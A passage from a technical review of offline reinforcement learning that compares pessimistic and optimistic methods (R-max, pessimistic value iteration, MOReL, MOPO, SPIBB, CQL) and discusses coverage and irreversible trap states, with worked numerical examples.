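An optimistic agent compares the upper limits and chooses B, as does an agent that compares the averages. A pessimistic agent compares the lower limits and chooses A.

Suppose A really is worth 0.6 and B gives a reward of 1 only half the time, so the chance of two successes in a row was one in four. An optimistic agent that can go on acting keeps taking B, and B's average drifts towards 0.5. After about 90 tries, B's upper limit falls below 0.643 and the agent switches to A, having lost about 9 in total. The offline agent never sees a third result from B, so it keeps choosing B and loses 0.1 on average every time it acts, for as long as anyone uses its policy.

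Pessimism can also leave an error uncorrected. If B is really worth 0.95, the pessimistic agent loses 0.35 every time it acts and never finds out.

### R-max in reverse

Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, turn R-max's fictitious state upside down. Their "pessimistic augmented MDP" contains the real states and one extra absorbing state. A state-action pair that appears in the record keeps its ordinary transitions and rewards, which the agent estimates from the observed frequencies. A pair that never appears pays 0 and leads with certainty to the absorbing state, which pays 0 for the rest of the run. R-max has the same arrangement with the highest possible reward in place of 0. (MOReL, a system from 2020, also plans in a pessimistic learned model.)

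In the example of the room with the job and the closed door, suppose the record comes from someone who always worked. Working is still worth 5, apart from a small allowance for error in the estimates. The agent now values opening the door at 0, so it works forever. Like R-max, it ignores the probability p that the better room is behind the door, so it keeps working even if p is 99 per cent, when opening the door would be worth 8.9 on average.

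Yin and Wang prove a guarantee for this method that makes no assumption about which policy produced the record. It requires only that the record is long enough for the rarest pair that this policy visits. For runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the loss compared with the best policy has two parts. One is estimation error, which shrinks as the number of recorded runs grows. The other is a constant:

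the sum, over the H steps, of the probability that the best policy has by then taken a pair missing from the record.

If the best policy has a 5 per cent chance of taking an unrecorded action at the sixth of ten steps, this constant is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. If the record covers everything the best policy does, the constant is 0. It cannot exceed H, but Yin and Wang note that some earlier constants could be of order H², which is more than any policy can lose. In a ten-step version of the door example, the best policy opens the door at once, so the constant is 10, while the actual loss is 9 − 5 = 4. More data of the same kind does not reduce this loss. Yin and Wang give the extreme example of a clumsy doctor who gives every patient the same treatment. No number of that doctor's records would show whether another treatment works better.

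### Pessimistic value iteration

Dividing pairs into recorded and unrecorded ones is not enough, as action B shows. It appears in the record, but only twice. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtract a penalty that depends on how much the record reveals about each pair. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step of a run and works backwards. At step h it computes

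Q̂ₕ(s,a) = [estimated reward + estimated average of V̂ₕ₊₁ over the next states] − Γₕ(s,a),

cuts the result off at 0 below and at H − h + 1 above, and sets V̂ₕ(s) to the highest Q̂ₕ(s,a). The policy takes the action that attains this maximum. The penalty Γ must be large enough that, with high probability, the bracket is within Γ of its correct value for every state, action and step at once.

For a finite table, a penalty of about H/√n is enough, ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of recorded tries. With H = 10, a pair that appears 400 times has a penalty of 0.5. A pair that appears once has a penalty of 10, which cancels any value it could have, so the agent would not open the door on the basis of a single recorded trip through it. Yin and Wang use a sharper penalty that depends on how much the outcomes vary. If all 400 tries gave the same result, the penalty falls from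 0.5 to about 10/400 = 0.025.

When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the penalty is a constant times √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where φ is the feature vector of the state-action pair. KWIK_LR-Rmax uses the same matrix Λ⁻¹, written Q, to decide when to answer ⊥ ("I don't know"). In the earlier example with 99 patients of context (1, 0), the square root is 0.1 for another such patient and 0.5 for an evenly mixed one. The KWIK learner answers ⊥ for the mixed patient, whereas pessimistic value iteration makes a prediction and subtracts a penalty five times as large as for another (1, 0) patient.

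Jin and colleagues split the loss of any such learner into three sources of error:

- *Spurious correlation* is the amount by which the learner overestimates the pairs that its own policy visits. The learner picks the policy because the estimates are high, and chance errors are one reason why they are high. If 100 actions are all worth 0 and the record has one try of each, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, no single estimate is biased. Yet the highest of the 100 will be about 2.5 on average.
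- *Intrinsic uncertainty* is the amount by which the learner underestimates the pairs that the best policy visits.
- *Optimisation error* arises if the learner fails to choose the best action according to its own estimates. It adds nothing to the loss of a learner that always does so.

Subtracting Γ removes the spurious correlation, because a value that starts at most Γ too high is no longer too high after the subtraction. An estimate that was already Γ too low ends up 2Γ too low, so the loss is at most

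2 × the sum of Γ over the pairs that the best policy visits, on average.

The learner doesn't know which pairs these are, but its loss depends only on them, so it can do better than whoever produced the data. If that person made the same bad move thousands of times and the right one often enough, the bad moves don't harm the learned policy. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the intrinsic uncertainty. In the linear setting, for any algorithm there is a problem and a dataset on which its loss is no smaller than theirs, up to factors of the number of features, the horizon and logarithms.

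### What each kind of error leads to

The proofs for optimism and pessimism are nearly mirror images. R-max's optimistic plan promises at least as much as the best policy really earns, so, leaving aside errors on known pairs, the agent's loss is at most

the probability that *the agent's* policy reaches an unknown pair × the largest possible value.

In the pessimistic world, every policy earns at most what it earns in the real one. The agent therefore earns at least what its plan promises, and its plan promises at least as much as the best policy would earn in the pessimistic world. The best policy earns less there than in reality only if it runs into something unknown, so the loss is at most

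the probability that *the best* policy reaches an unknown pair × the largest possible value.

The two bounds look alike but have different consequences for learning. An optimistic agent actually visits unknown pairs, and each visit adds data until the pair is known. A pessimistic agent doesn't follow the best policy, so it never makes that policy's visits to unknown pairs or collects the data they would provide. Its loss can therefore continue indefinitely.

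| | Optimism | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Error that causes loss | Overestimating what the agent does | Underestimating what the best policy does |
| Effect on the agent | It goes where its estimate is wrong | It stays away from where its estimate is wrong |
| New data about the error | Yes, if it can act | None |
| Loss is small when | The agent has acted for long enough | The record already covers the best policy |

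Acting is the only thing that limits an optimistic agent's errors, so nothing limits them when it cannot act. A pessimistic agent's bound does not depend on acting, so it still holds. An agent that can act but remains pessimistic gives up the chance to correct its errors by acting.

### Covering one policy instead of all of them

Researchers measure coverage by comparing how often a policy would visit each pair with how often the pair appears in the data. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define a coefficient C^π as the smallest number for which

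(share of its time that π spends on a pair) ≤ C^π × (share of the data on that pair)

holds for every pair. In the two-action example, always taking A has a coefficient of 1,002/1,000 = 1.002, and always taking B has one of 1,002/2 = 501. The error in a policy's estimated value grows with the square root of the coefficient, which is 22 times larger for B, just as B's margin is 22 times larger than A's.

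Before pessimism, most guarantees needed a small coefficient for every policy. The bound on a greedy learner's loss that Lobel and Parr describe includes the prediction error for whichever policy the learner picks. That choice depends partly on the data and can't be known in advance, so the safe assumption is that the data cover every policy. Jiang and Xie show how demanding this is with a tree in which each sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and 30 steps there are about a billion paths, and no dataset can give every path a coefficient below a billion. Pessimism removes the chosen policy's prediction error from the bound, because the policy's value is no longer overestimated, so the data have to cover only one good path.

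That path need not be the best one. A pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, so its guarantee is still useful when the record omits the best treatment plan but contains many examples of a decent one. Nobody has to specify in advance which policies the data cover.

*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives the best possible rates, up to constants and logarithms, for problems with finitely many states and actions. If every state-action pair that any policy can reach appears in the data with probability at least d at each step, then H³/(dε²) recorded runs of H steps are enough to come within ε of the best value. If the data cover only one best policy, with coverage coefficient C, the number is H³SC/ε², where S is the number of states. With H = 10, S = 10, C = 2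 and ε = 1, the second formula gives 20,000 runs, however rare the other pairs are. The first gives 10 million if the rarest pair appears once in 10,000 runs.

### Is pessimism really the best rule?

Under full coverage, Yin and colleagues note, simply trusting the averages already reaches the best possible rate. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, make a broader objection. They consider a single choice among k actions, given a record with a fixed number of tries of each, and study every rule that picks the action with the highest

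average + α/√(number of tries).

A negative α gives pessimism, a positive α gives optimism, and α = 0 uses the averages alone. As long as α is not too large in either direction, all these rules have the same worst-case loss, up to a logarithmic factor. That loss is of order 1/√n, where n is the number of tries of the least-tried action. In the worst case, that action may be either the best or the worst, and the record is not enough to determine which.

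No rule does well on every individual problem either. Xiao and colleagues consider two actions. A rule that leans towards one action does extremely well when that action is better, but no single rule can match both the rule that favours the first action and the rule that favours the second. They prove that, for any rule, there are problems on which its loss is many times that of another worst-case optimal rule, and that this ratio grows without limit as the data increase.

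Whether optimism or pessimism chooses better depends on the data already collected. Suppose that nine treatments have each had 1,000 trials and cure one patient in ten, while a tenth has had a single trial. Pessimism picks one of the nine. Optimism picks the tenth, which is the right choice if the nine are the worst available. If the nine are instead good and the tenth is bad, pessimism picks a good treatment and optimism picks the bad one.

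The cases that favour pessimism are more common when there are many actions, because pessimism needs only one good action to be well tried, while optimism needs all the bad actions to be well tried. Xiao and colleagues consider problems where a random half of the actions are well tried and the others have been tried once each. Pessimism has the smaller bound on its loss in at least 99.6 per cent of cases with ten actions, but in only 50 per cent with two. In their simulations, which measure the actual loss, pessimism becomes the best of the three rules on nearly all problems as the number of actions grows.

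The worst-case tie also depends on allowing cases where the best action has little data. Rashidinejad and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the best action makes up a fixed share of the data. Suppose it has been tried 1,000 times and always gives a reward of 0.5, while 100 other actions have been tried once each and give a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. At least one of the 100 almost certainly gave 1, so an agent that chooses the highest average picks such an action and gets 0.25 on average instead of 0.5. A pessimistic agent, with margins wide enough for all 101 actions, calculates a lower limit of 0.436 for the best action and negative limits for the others, so it chooses the best action. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that choosing by averages can lose a constant amount in this way however large the dataset is, while the pessimistic agent's loss shrinks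 towards zero as the dataset grows.

Their results also limit this defence. If the best action makes up more than half the data, copying the most common action works better than pessimism. When each of 100 records has a 91 per cent chance of showing the best action, copying picks the wrong action with a probability below 10⁻²³. No single setting of the pessimistic margin can match copying in such cases and also be optimal when the best action is rarer. They show that this disadvantage disappears when there are at least two situations to choose in, where pessimism has the best possible rate for every level of coverage.

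Xiao and colleagues also justify pessimism by comparing a rule's loss with how hard it is to estimate the best action's value, even for someone told which action is best. By this standard pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while optimism and averaging can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor. The standard requires a small loss only when the record is informative about the best action. That is reasonable if the record comes from people who were trying to do the task well, but it is a poor standard if the record is mostly failures.

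There are other cautious rules besides pessimism. Jiang and Xie give an example in which maximising the guaranteed reward and minimising the largest possible regret lead to different choices, and randomising halves that regret. In the door example, working for ever risks losing 4 and opening the door risks losing 5. An agent that opens the door with probability 4/9 expects to lose 2.2 whichever room is behind it, but if the pit is there, the agent falls in 44 per cent of the time.

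### From tables to large problems

For large state spaces, Jiang and Xie describe a method that reverses the optimism of Russo and Van Roy. The learner keeps every value function in its class that is consistent with the data, scores each policy by the lowest value any of these functions gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. The class must contain the true value function of every candidate policy. It must also be closed under the value equation of the policy the learner is to compete with, meaning that applying this equation to any function in the class gives another function in the class. A richer class can violate closure more than a smaller one, whereas in ordinary supervised learning a richer class does no harm to this kind of fit. This makes it hard to choose a class, especially as the learner cannot try out the resulting policies.

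Steier identifies coverage as the limiting factor in offline learning, because poor coverage can make a guarantee meaningless no matter how simple the problem is. He recommends estimating coverage before using a learned policy and, where it is poor, reporting a range for the policy's value and delaying deployment until more data arrive. He says it is an open problem what can be guaranteed when the true value function lies outside the class of functions the learner considers. Yin and colleagues review a compromise between fixed data and free exploration, in which the learner may gather new data but can change its policy only a few times.

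## How well does pessimism work for agents trained on fixed data?

A learner with a finite table can look up how often each state-action pair appears in its data, but a walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so almost no pair it meets will exactly match a recorded one. If it treated every unrecorded pair as unknown, it would have almost no actions left to choose from. Its designer needs another way to tell where a learned model is reliable, or a sensible fallback where it is not. The best-known methods date from 2017 to 2020. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an overview from August 2026, still presents two of them, MOReL and MOPO, as the usual ways to build pessimism into a learned model.

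### MOReL: a halting state for unknown pairs

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) takes the division into known and unknown from E3 and R-max, but uses it to discourage the agent from entering unfamiliar states instead of encouraging it to explore them.

1. It trains four neural networks on the record to predict the next state. The networks start from different random weights and see the data in different orders.
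2. For any state-action pair, it measures the largest distance between two of the four predictions. If this is below a threshold, the pair counts as known.
3. It builds a model in which known pairs behave as the networks predict. Unknown pairs lead with certainty to an extra state, HALT, which has no exit and pays −κ at every step.
4. It trains a policy entirely inside this model.

The guarantee assumes an ideal detector, which marks a pair as known only if the predicted next-state probabilities are within α of the true ones. Suppose rewards lie between −Rmax and Rmax, κ equals Rmax, and the agent plans perfectly and knows how runs start. Its loss compared with the best policy is then at most

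4γRmax α/(1 − γ)² + (2Rmax/(1 − γ)) × E[γᵀ],

where T is the step at which the best policy first takes an unknown pair. With γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, the second term is 7 if that always happens at step 10 and only 0.1 if it happens at step 50. An α of 0.01 adds 3.6. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no offline algorithm can avoid the second term, up to a logarithmic factor.

The 2020 MOReL experiments used four simulated robots, with five million-step datasets for each. A partly trained policy with varying amounts of noise produced the data. MOReL had the best average score on 12 of the 20 datasets, and the next best method did on 5. On the one-legged hopper, the policy that produced the data scored about 1,000, the best earlier method scored 2,774 and MOReL scored 3,642. The same planner without the HALT state did about as well as earlier methods at first, but on three of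 the robots its policy often got worse after a few hundred updates, apparently because it was exploiting errors in the model.

MOReL's scores depended heavily on the source of the data. When the data came from an untrained, random policy, its score fell to 2,354 on the hopper and from 3,663 to 1,001 on a four-legged robot.

### MOPO: a charge for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the threshold with a gradual penalty. Their agent trains in a learned model with the reward

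r(s,a) − λu(s,a),

where u estimates the model's error on the pair and λ sets how much that error costs. An agent can therefore cross a short unfamiliar stretch and come back. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the theory sets λ to 9, so a single step with u = 0.1 costs 0.9. A single unknown step in MOReL leads to an endless run of penalties, worth −9 when κ = 1.

If u is never smaller than the true error, the learned policy's return is at least that of any other policy π minus 2λ times the discounted total of u along π's path in the model. For example, if u is 0.01 at every step of the best policy's path, that total is 0.1 and the learned policy's return is at most 1.8 below the best policy's. u should be small along the path of the policy that produced the data, so the learned policy should do about as well as that policy or better.

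In practice, each network in the ensemble predicts a spread as well as a next state, and u is the largest of these spreads. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee, and they leave the designer to choose λ. The spread also rises wherever the world is random, no matter how much data the agent has.

MOPO did best where the agent had to go beyond its data. One 2020 test used data from a simulated cheetah learning to run, but changed the rewards to favour jumping. Under the new rewards, the best recorded run scored 1,809, MOPO scored 4,017, and MOPO without its penalty scored 2,971. In a second test, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle to the recorded direction. The best recorded run scored 2,312, MOPO scored 2,531, and MOPO without its penalty scored 14.

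MOPO's results were uneven on D4RL, a standard set of offline datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. It scored highest on all three datasets that recorded a learner's whole training history. On hopper data of which half came from an expert, it scored 23.7, while copying the recorded actions scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (November 2026) still reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance when the data contain it.

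### SPIBB: falling back on the old policy

The data often comes from a system already in use that works tolerably well. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, call this system's policy the baseline and aim never to do much worse. Their method, SPIBB, sets a threshold N on the number of times a state-action pair appears in the data. In each state, the new policy takes every action below the threshold as often as the baseline did, and gives the remaining probability to whichever other action has the highest estimated value.

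Suppose the baseline chooses A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent, and the record contains too few tries of C. If B looks better than A, the new policy chooses B 80 per cent of the time and C 20 per cent.

Laroche and colleagues compare SPIBB, which copies the baseline policy where data are sparse, to a knows-what-it-knows learner that asks the baseline for help. But the baseline is a stored policy, not a mentor who can answer while the agent acts. Copying the baseline also differs from assuming the worst. If the baseline opened the closed door one time in a hundred, and the data are too sparse to show what is behind it, SPIBB will keep opening it one time in a hundred, while a pessimistic agent would stop.

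With probability 1 − δ, the new policy's value falls short of the baseline's by at most

(4Vmax/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) ln(2SA2ˢ/δ)) − (the improvement predicted by the learned model),

with S states, A actions and Vmax the largest possible value. For a grid of 25 states with four actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and Vmax = 1, the first term is 128 at N = 20, although no policy can lose more than 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 33 million tries of each pair.

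The experiments are therefore a better guide to how SPIBB behaves at practical settings. On such a grid, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and averaged the worst 1 per cent of results. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Planning with observed averages improved on the baseline overall but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the data held only one or two examples of them. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in its worst runs, except with a low threshold on the smallest datasets.

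A rival method that subtracted a penalty for rare actions did about as well on average, but only with the penalty set at 0.003. At 0.004 the agent ignored the goal and stayed in the well-recorded centre of the grid, and at 0.002 it behaved as if there were no penalty. Tuning the penalty requires a way to test policies. The obvious offline test weights each recorded run by how likely the new policy was to produce it compared with the old one, and Jiang and Xie show that the data this needs can grow exponentially with the length of a run. If the new policy can be twice as likely as the old one to take each action, the weight on a 30-step run can reach about a billion.

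SPIBB's caution hurts its performance when the baseline is poor. In random 50-state worlds with a bad baseline, planning with averages beat SPIBB on small datasets. With a very good baseline, only SPIBB remained safe in the worst 1 per cent of runs.

A relaxed version of SPIBB is allowed to choose actions with little data less often than the baseline did, but not more often. It loses the guarantee but did better in most of the original tests, a contrast that *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) also notes. Both versions need the baseline's action probabilities. If these were not kept, the designer can estimate them from the data, and *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for that case.

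### When does offline learning beat copying?

MOPO's failure on the hopper raises the question of whether an agent with good data should simply imitate it. The simplest form of imitation, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the recorded action in each state and ignores rewards. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two for tasks whose total reward is at most 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bounds on the loss are

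cloning: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/n

pessimistic learning: √(CSH/n) + CSH/n,

where C is the coverage coefficient of the best policy, H the horizon and n the number of recorded steps. With 100 states, a horizon of 100, a million steps and perfect expert data (C = 1), the bounds are 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for pessimistic learning. If C is 1.02, the bound for cloning rises to 1.01, which says nothing, and the other stays at 0.11. More data would shrink the pessimistic bound, but not the 1.00 that comes from the expert's imperfection.

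With perfect expert data, no method can improve on cloning in the worst case. Kumar and colleagues find that offline learning can do better if the agent starts from different states than the expert did, if the data are noisy and the task is long, or if only a few states are critical. For example, a robot crossing an open room can take many headings towards a doorway. Rewards help it find all the good ones, whereas a cloning agent has to copy the expert's choices. This advantage disappears on a cliff path, where every step is critical.

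They tested this with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the data. The table gives percentage success rates on simulated robot tasks. The noisy dataset was the same size as the expert dataset but included failed attempts.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
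| Open and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

Failed attempts help because they show the learner what follows a mistake. Without tuning, conservative Q-learning (CQL) generally did no better than behavioural cloning. The tuning used only recorded data, and even with it, cloning did slightly better on a door-opening task with human demonstrations, scoring 86 per cent against CQL's 79.

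### Good behaviour from the wrong rewards

An agent can score well without learning from its rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents with five offline algorithms after replacing the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. On many datasets the agents still did well, often better than cloning and occasionally better than agents trained on the true rewards.

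The hopper shows how this can happen. Recording stops when the robot falls, so the data contain nothing about what happens next, and a pessimistic agent assumes the worst. Suppose rewards can range from −1 to 1, γ = 0.9, and every recorded reward is 0. Staying within the data forever then has a value of 0, while falling after t steps has a value of −10 × 0.9ᵗ, or −3.5 when t = 10. The agent therefore learns to stay upright as long as it can, and in most of the hopper data the longest runs also have the highest true reward.

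Li and colleagues prove that, in general, a sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves as if it had to maximise its rewards without ever leaving the data. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the rewards hardly matter. The learner does well if either the rewards are right or the data have this helpful bias, provided the data cover the best policy.

The effect largely disappears without the bias. All recorded runs of the simulated cheetah last 1,000 steps, whether good or bad, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning. Data from many different policies also weakened the effect because it contained several ways to survive, some of them poor. Varied data can therefore hurt an agent whose rewards are unreliable. If the bias favors behavior the user doesn't want, even correct rewards may not be enough to overcome it.

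Li and colleagues also used the effect for safety. They deleted every recorded step that had a safety cost and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. In preliminary tests, the results were comparable to those of the best specialised methods. Safety costs were generally low except in one family of tasks, where the other methods also did poorly.

### Mistaken detectors and wasted data

The guarantees for MOReL and MOPO assume that the agent never underestimates its model's error, but neural networks don't ensure this. Networks with the same design, data and training objective can make the same wrong prediction. For example, if a ball on a ridge always rolls either left or right, a network that minimises squared error predicts the average, a ball that stays on the ridge. Several such networks will tend to make the same prediction, so a test based on their disagreement would mark the state-action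 pair as known. A test based on predicted spread, like MOPO's, makes the opposite error and penalises the pair even if the data contain thousands of examples of it.

Pessimism can also keep an agent from using what its model has learned correctly. In *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2024) built a square world in which the data came only from a diagonal strip through the middle and the high rewards were in one corner. MOPO's agent never reached the corner. Their method, ORPO, trains an extra policy with a bonus for uncertainty, so that its simulated runs go further from the data. It then replaces the bonus with MOPO's penalty and trains the final policy on those runs as well.

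Zhai and colleagues report that their method, ORPO, scored 30 per cent higher than pessimistic baselines on D4RL, but the gain was uneven. On a cheetah dataset, ORPO scored 72.8 against MOPO's 62.5. On one hopper dataset, it averaged 30.4, with a standard deviation of 37.4, while another model-based method scored 92.8.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work keeps the penalty and improves the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to train controllers for real robots from recorded data.

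Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a different detector for unknown state-action pairs. Their network gives each combination of state, action and next state an "energy", which is low if the combination is plausible. During training, it learns to separate real next states from fakes that differ only slightly, which sharpens the boundary between plausible and implausible. To make a prediction, the agent searches for the next state with the lowest energy. If even that energy is above a threshold, the agent treats the pair as unknown and ends the simulated run, much as in MOReL. Otherwise it subtracts a penalty based on how much the value estimates from several such networks disagree. For the guarantee to hold, this penalty has to be reliable only on known pairs.

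Their results from February 2026 cover 12 D4RL datasets for the hopper, the cheetah and a two-legged walker. The last column averages the four cheetah datasets, where a long run doesn't mean the policy is good.

| Method | Learns a model? | All 12 datasets | Cheetah only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Yes | 80.8 | 74 |
| MOBILE | Yes | 80.0 | 73 |
| EDAC | No | 76.0 | 65 |
| MOPO | Yes | 70.3 | 69 |
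| CQL | No | 61.6 | 55 |

The lead over MOBILE, a 2023 method that also penalises disagreement about values, is too small to mean much, because scores for the same algorithm vary far more between papers. MOPO averages 70.3 in this table but about 37 in its own paper. When Fang and colleagues reran EMPO, an earlier energy-based method, with its official code, it averaged 35.3, far below the published results.

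Other researchers question the penalty itself. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that penalties for uncertainty prevent agents from making full use of what their models have learned. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) drops these penalties and simulates each run in one world drawn from a set of plausible ones. The policy can use the whole history of the run to infer which world it is in.

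In the door example, such an agent would open the door if it put the chance of the better room above 56 per cent, or above 19 per cent if it could step back out of the pit. It can't learn that chance from the record of someone who always worked, so the estimate has to come from the designer's assumptions or from how the networks happen to extrapolate.

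## Why do optimism and pessimism both fail when some mistakes are permanent?

An agent can find out what is behind the closed door by opening it, but if the pit is there, it learns this too late to avoid falling in. An optimist always opens the door and a pessimist never does, so the optimist is badly wrong when there is a pit and the pessimist is badly wrong when there isn't.

### How an optimist enters a trap

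R-max assumes the best about any action it has tried fewer than m times, so it enters any trap whose entrance is near enough that the optimistic estimate exceeds what it already earns. In the room, one trip through the door traps the agent, and the door stays unknown because the agent can't go back to try it another m − 1 times. In the pit, it tries each available action m times, assuming a reward of 1, and gets 0 each time.

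An action that is only occasionally fatal is hardly safer if the learner must try it m times. In the earlier world with ten states and two actions, m was 450. If an action leads into a trap one time in a hundred, the chance of trying it 450 times without being trapped is 0.99⁴⁵⁰, or about 1 per cent.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without resets, gives the chance that an agent is still outside a trap after t steps as the product of the terms (1 − ε_τ), where ε_τ is the chance of entering a trap at step τ. At a constant risk of one in 10,000 per step, this is 37 per cent after 10,000 steps and about one in 22,000 after 100,000. If someone returns the agent to its start every 100 steps, the risk is at most 1 per cent per episode. The product goes to zero only if the risks add up to infinity, so *REVERSAL-BENCH* goes too far when it concludes that an agent without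 resets inevitably ends in a trap wherever it cannot avoid the hazard completely. If the risk is 0.1 on the first step and halves on every later one, the risks add up to 0.2, and the agent has at least an 80 per cent chance of never falling in.

An agent could therefore survive if its risky experiments became rare quickly enough, but the usual algorithms keep experimenting for too long. Kosoy observes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that algorithms designed to learn broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

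### Why the guarantees permit it

Kakade's count of poor steps stops growing once the agent is in the pit, so it is one for the KWIK-Rmax agent that opens the door on its first step. If a ladder lets the agent climb out on its next move, the mistake reduces its return by 0.95 instead of 5, but with ε = 0.5 the count is still one.

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain why theorists judge an agent from the state it has reached. An agent's first action might move it permanently into one of two separate worlds, one of which generally gives higher rewards than the other. The agent has no basis for choosing between them, so a measure that penalised the wrong choice would penalise bad luck.

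Guarantees about average reward make a similar allowance. Brafman and Tennenholtz define a policy's value as its long-run average from the worst possible starting state. If the pit exists, it is the worst start, so every policy has value 0 and even an agent at the bottom of the pit meets its target. If the better room exists, the policy of opening the door and staying in the better room averages 1 from either room, so only an agent that opens the door meets the target. Kearns and Singh use the same worst-start benchmark when they extend E3's average-reward guarantee to worlds with traps. Their main proof avoids the issue by assuming that a policy's long-run average does not depend on where it starts. The room with the pit violates this assumption, because working averages 0.5 in the room and 0 in the pit.

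Brafman and Tennenholtz give the example of an agent that starts in a state where one action is right and any other leads to a very poor state. Without prior knowledge, the agent can't know which action is right, and even if it happens to take that action, it can't tell that the action is good until it has tried the others. An agent can therefore learn to act well only in states that it can visit many times, which is why they think their result matters mainly where every state can be reached from every other.

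When some mistakes are permanent, no algorithm can do well in every world. Kosoy describes a world in which action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step and action *b* leads to a state that gives 0 forever, and a second world in which the actions are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in before its first move. If it chooses *a* first with probability q, its expected loss over T steps is about (1 − q)T in the first world and qT in the second, and at least one of these is T/2 or more. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They object to measures that count an agent in Hell as successful, because a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

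### Helicopters and chemical plants

In 2005, while working on autonomous helicopters, Abbeel and Ng wrote that they did not believe E3 was practical for many robots, despite its strong theory. E3's exploration policy would steer a helicopter towards the flight conditions where its model is least accurate, including some that end in a crash. In a chemical plant, they warned, the same policy might well cause an explosion.

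The team's first helicopter crash happened while a human pilot was exploring the limits of what the helicopter could do. The pilot moved the sticks through their extreme ranges, which strained the rotor head until it disintegrated in mid-air. None of the dozens of policies the team had computed simply to fly well ever deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth in this way. This is one team's experience and not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the danger came from the aim of exploring, since the pilot already knew how to fly. The team's solution was to start from a teacher's demonstration and never explore on purpose.

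### The theorem about the curious cat

R-max tries each action a limited number of times, which leaves open whether a more careful explorer could learn everything and survive. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that one kind of very general learner cannot do both in a dangerous world.

Their agent may face any environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. The environment can depend on the whole history, so it need not be an MDP, and it never restarts. Value ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means receiving the highest reward forever. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its own value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. This is a weak requirement, because an agent meets it even in a trap,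 where no better value is available.

The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, which is that the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1. For any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will then, with probability 1, either make the event happen or lose access to it. An event stays accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed course of action, followed for a fixed number of steps, would bring it about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's word, "incapacitated".

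The proof first shows that such an agent tries everything infinitely often.

1. Suppose the agent keeps passing a lever, has pulled it 99 times without much benefit, and never pulls it again.
2. Consider a second environment that is identical up to the hundredth pull and from then on pays the highest reward for ever. A program can calculate this one too, and the agent's experience fits both equally well.
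3. In the second environment the agent could reach a value of 1 at any time by pulling once more. It never does, and by the No Heaven assumption its value stays clearly below 1.
4. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts what it promised. So it must pull again, and the same argument applies after any number of pulls.

By induction, this holds for courses of action of any length, not just single actions. The chances of surviving each pull multiply, so if each pull has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving ten million pulls is about one in 22,000, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. Opening the door once is enough to destroy the agent. It faces the room again at every step for as long as it works, so it eventually opens the door.

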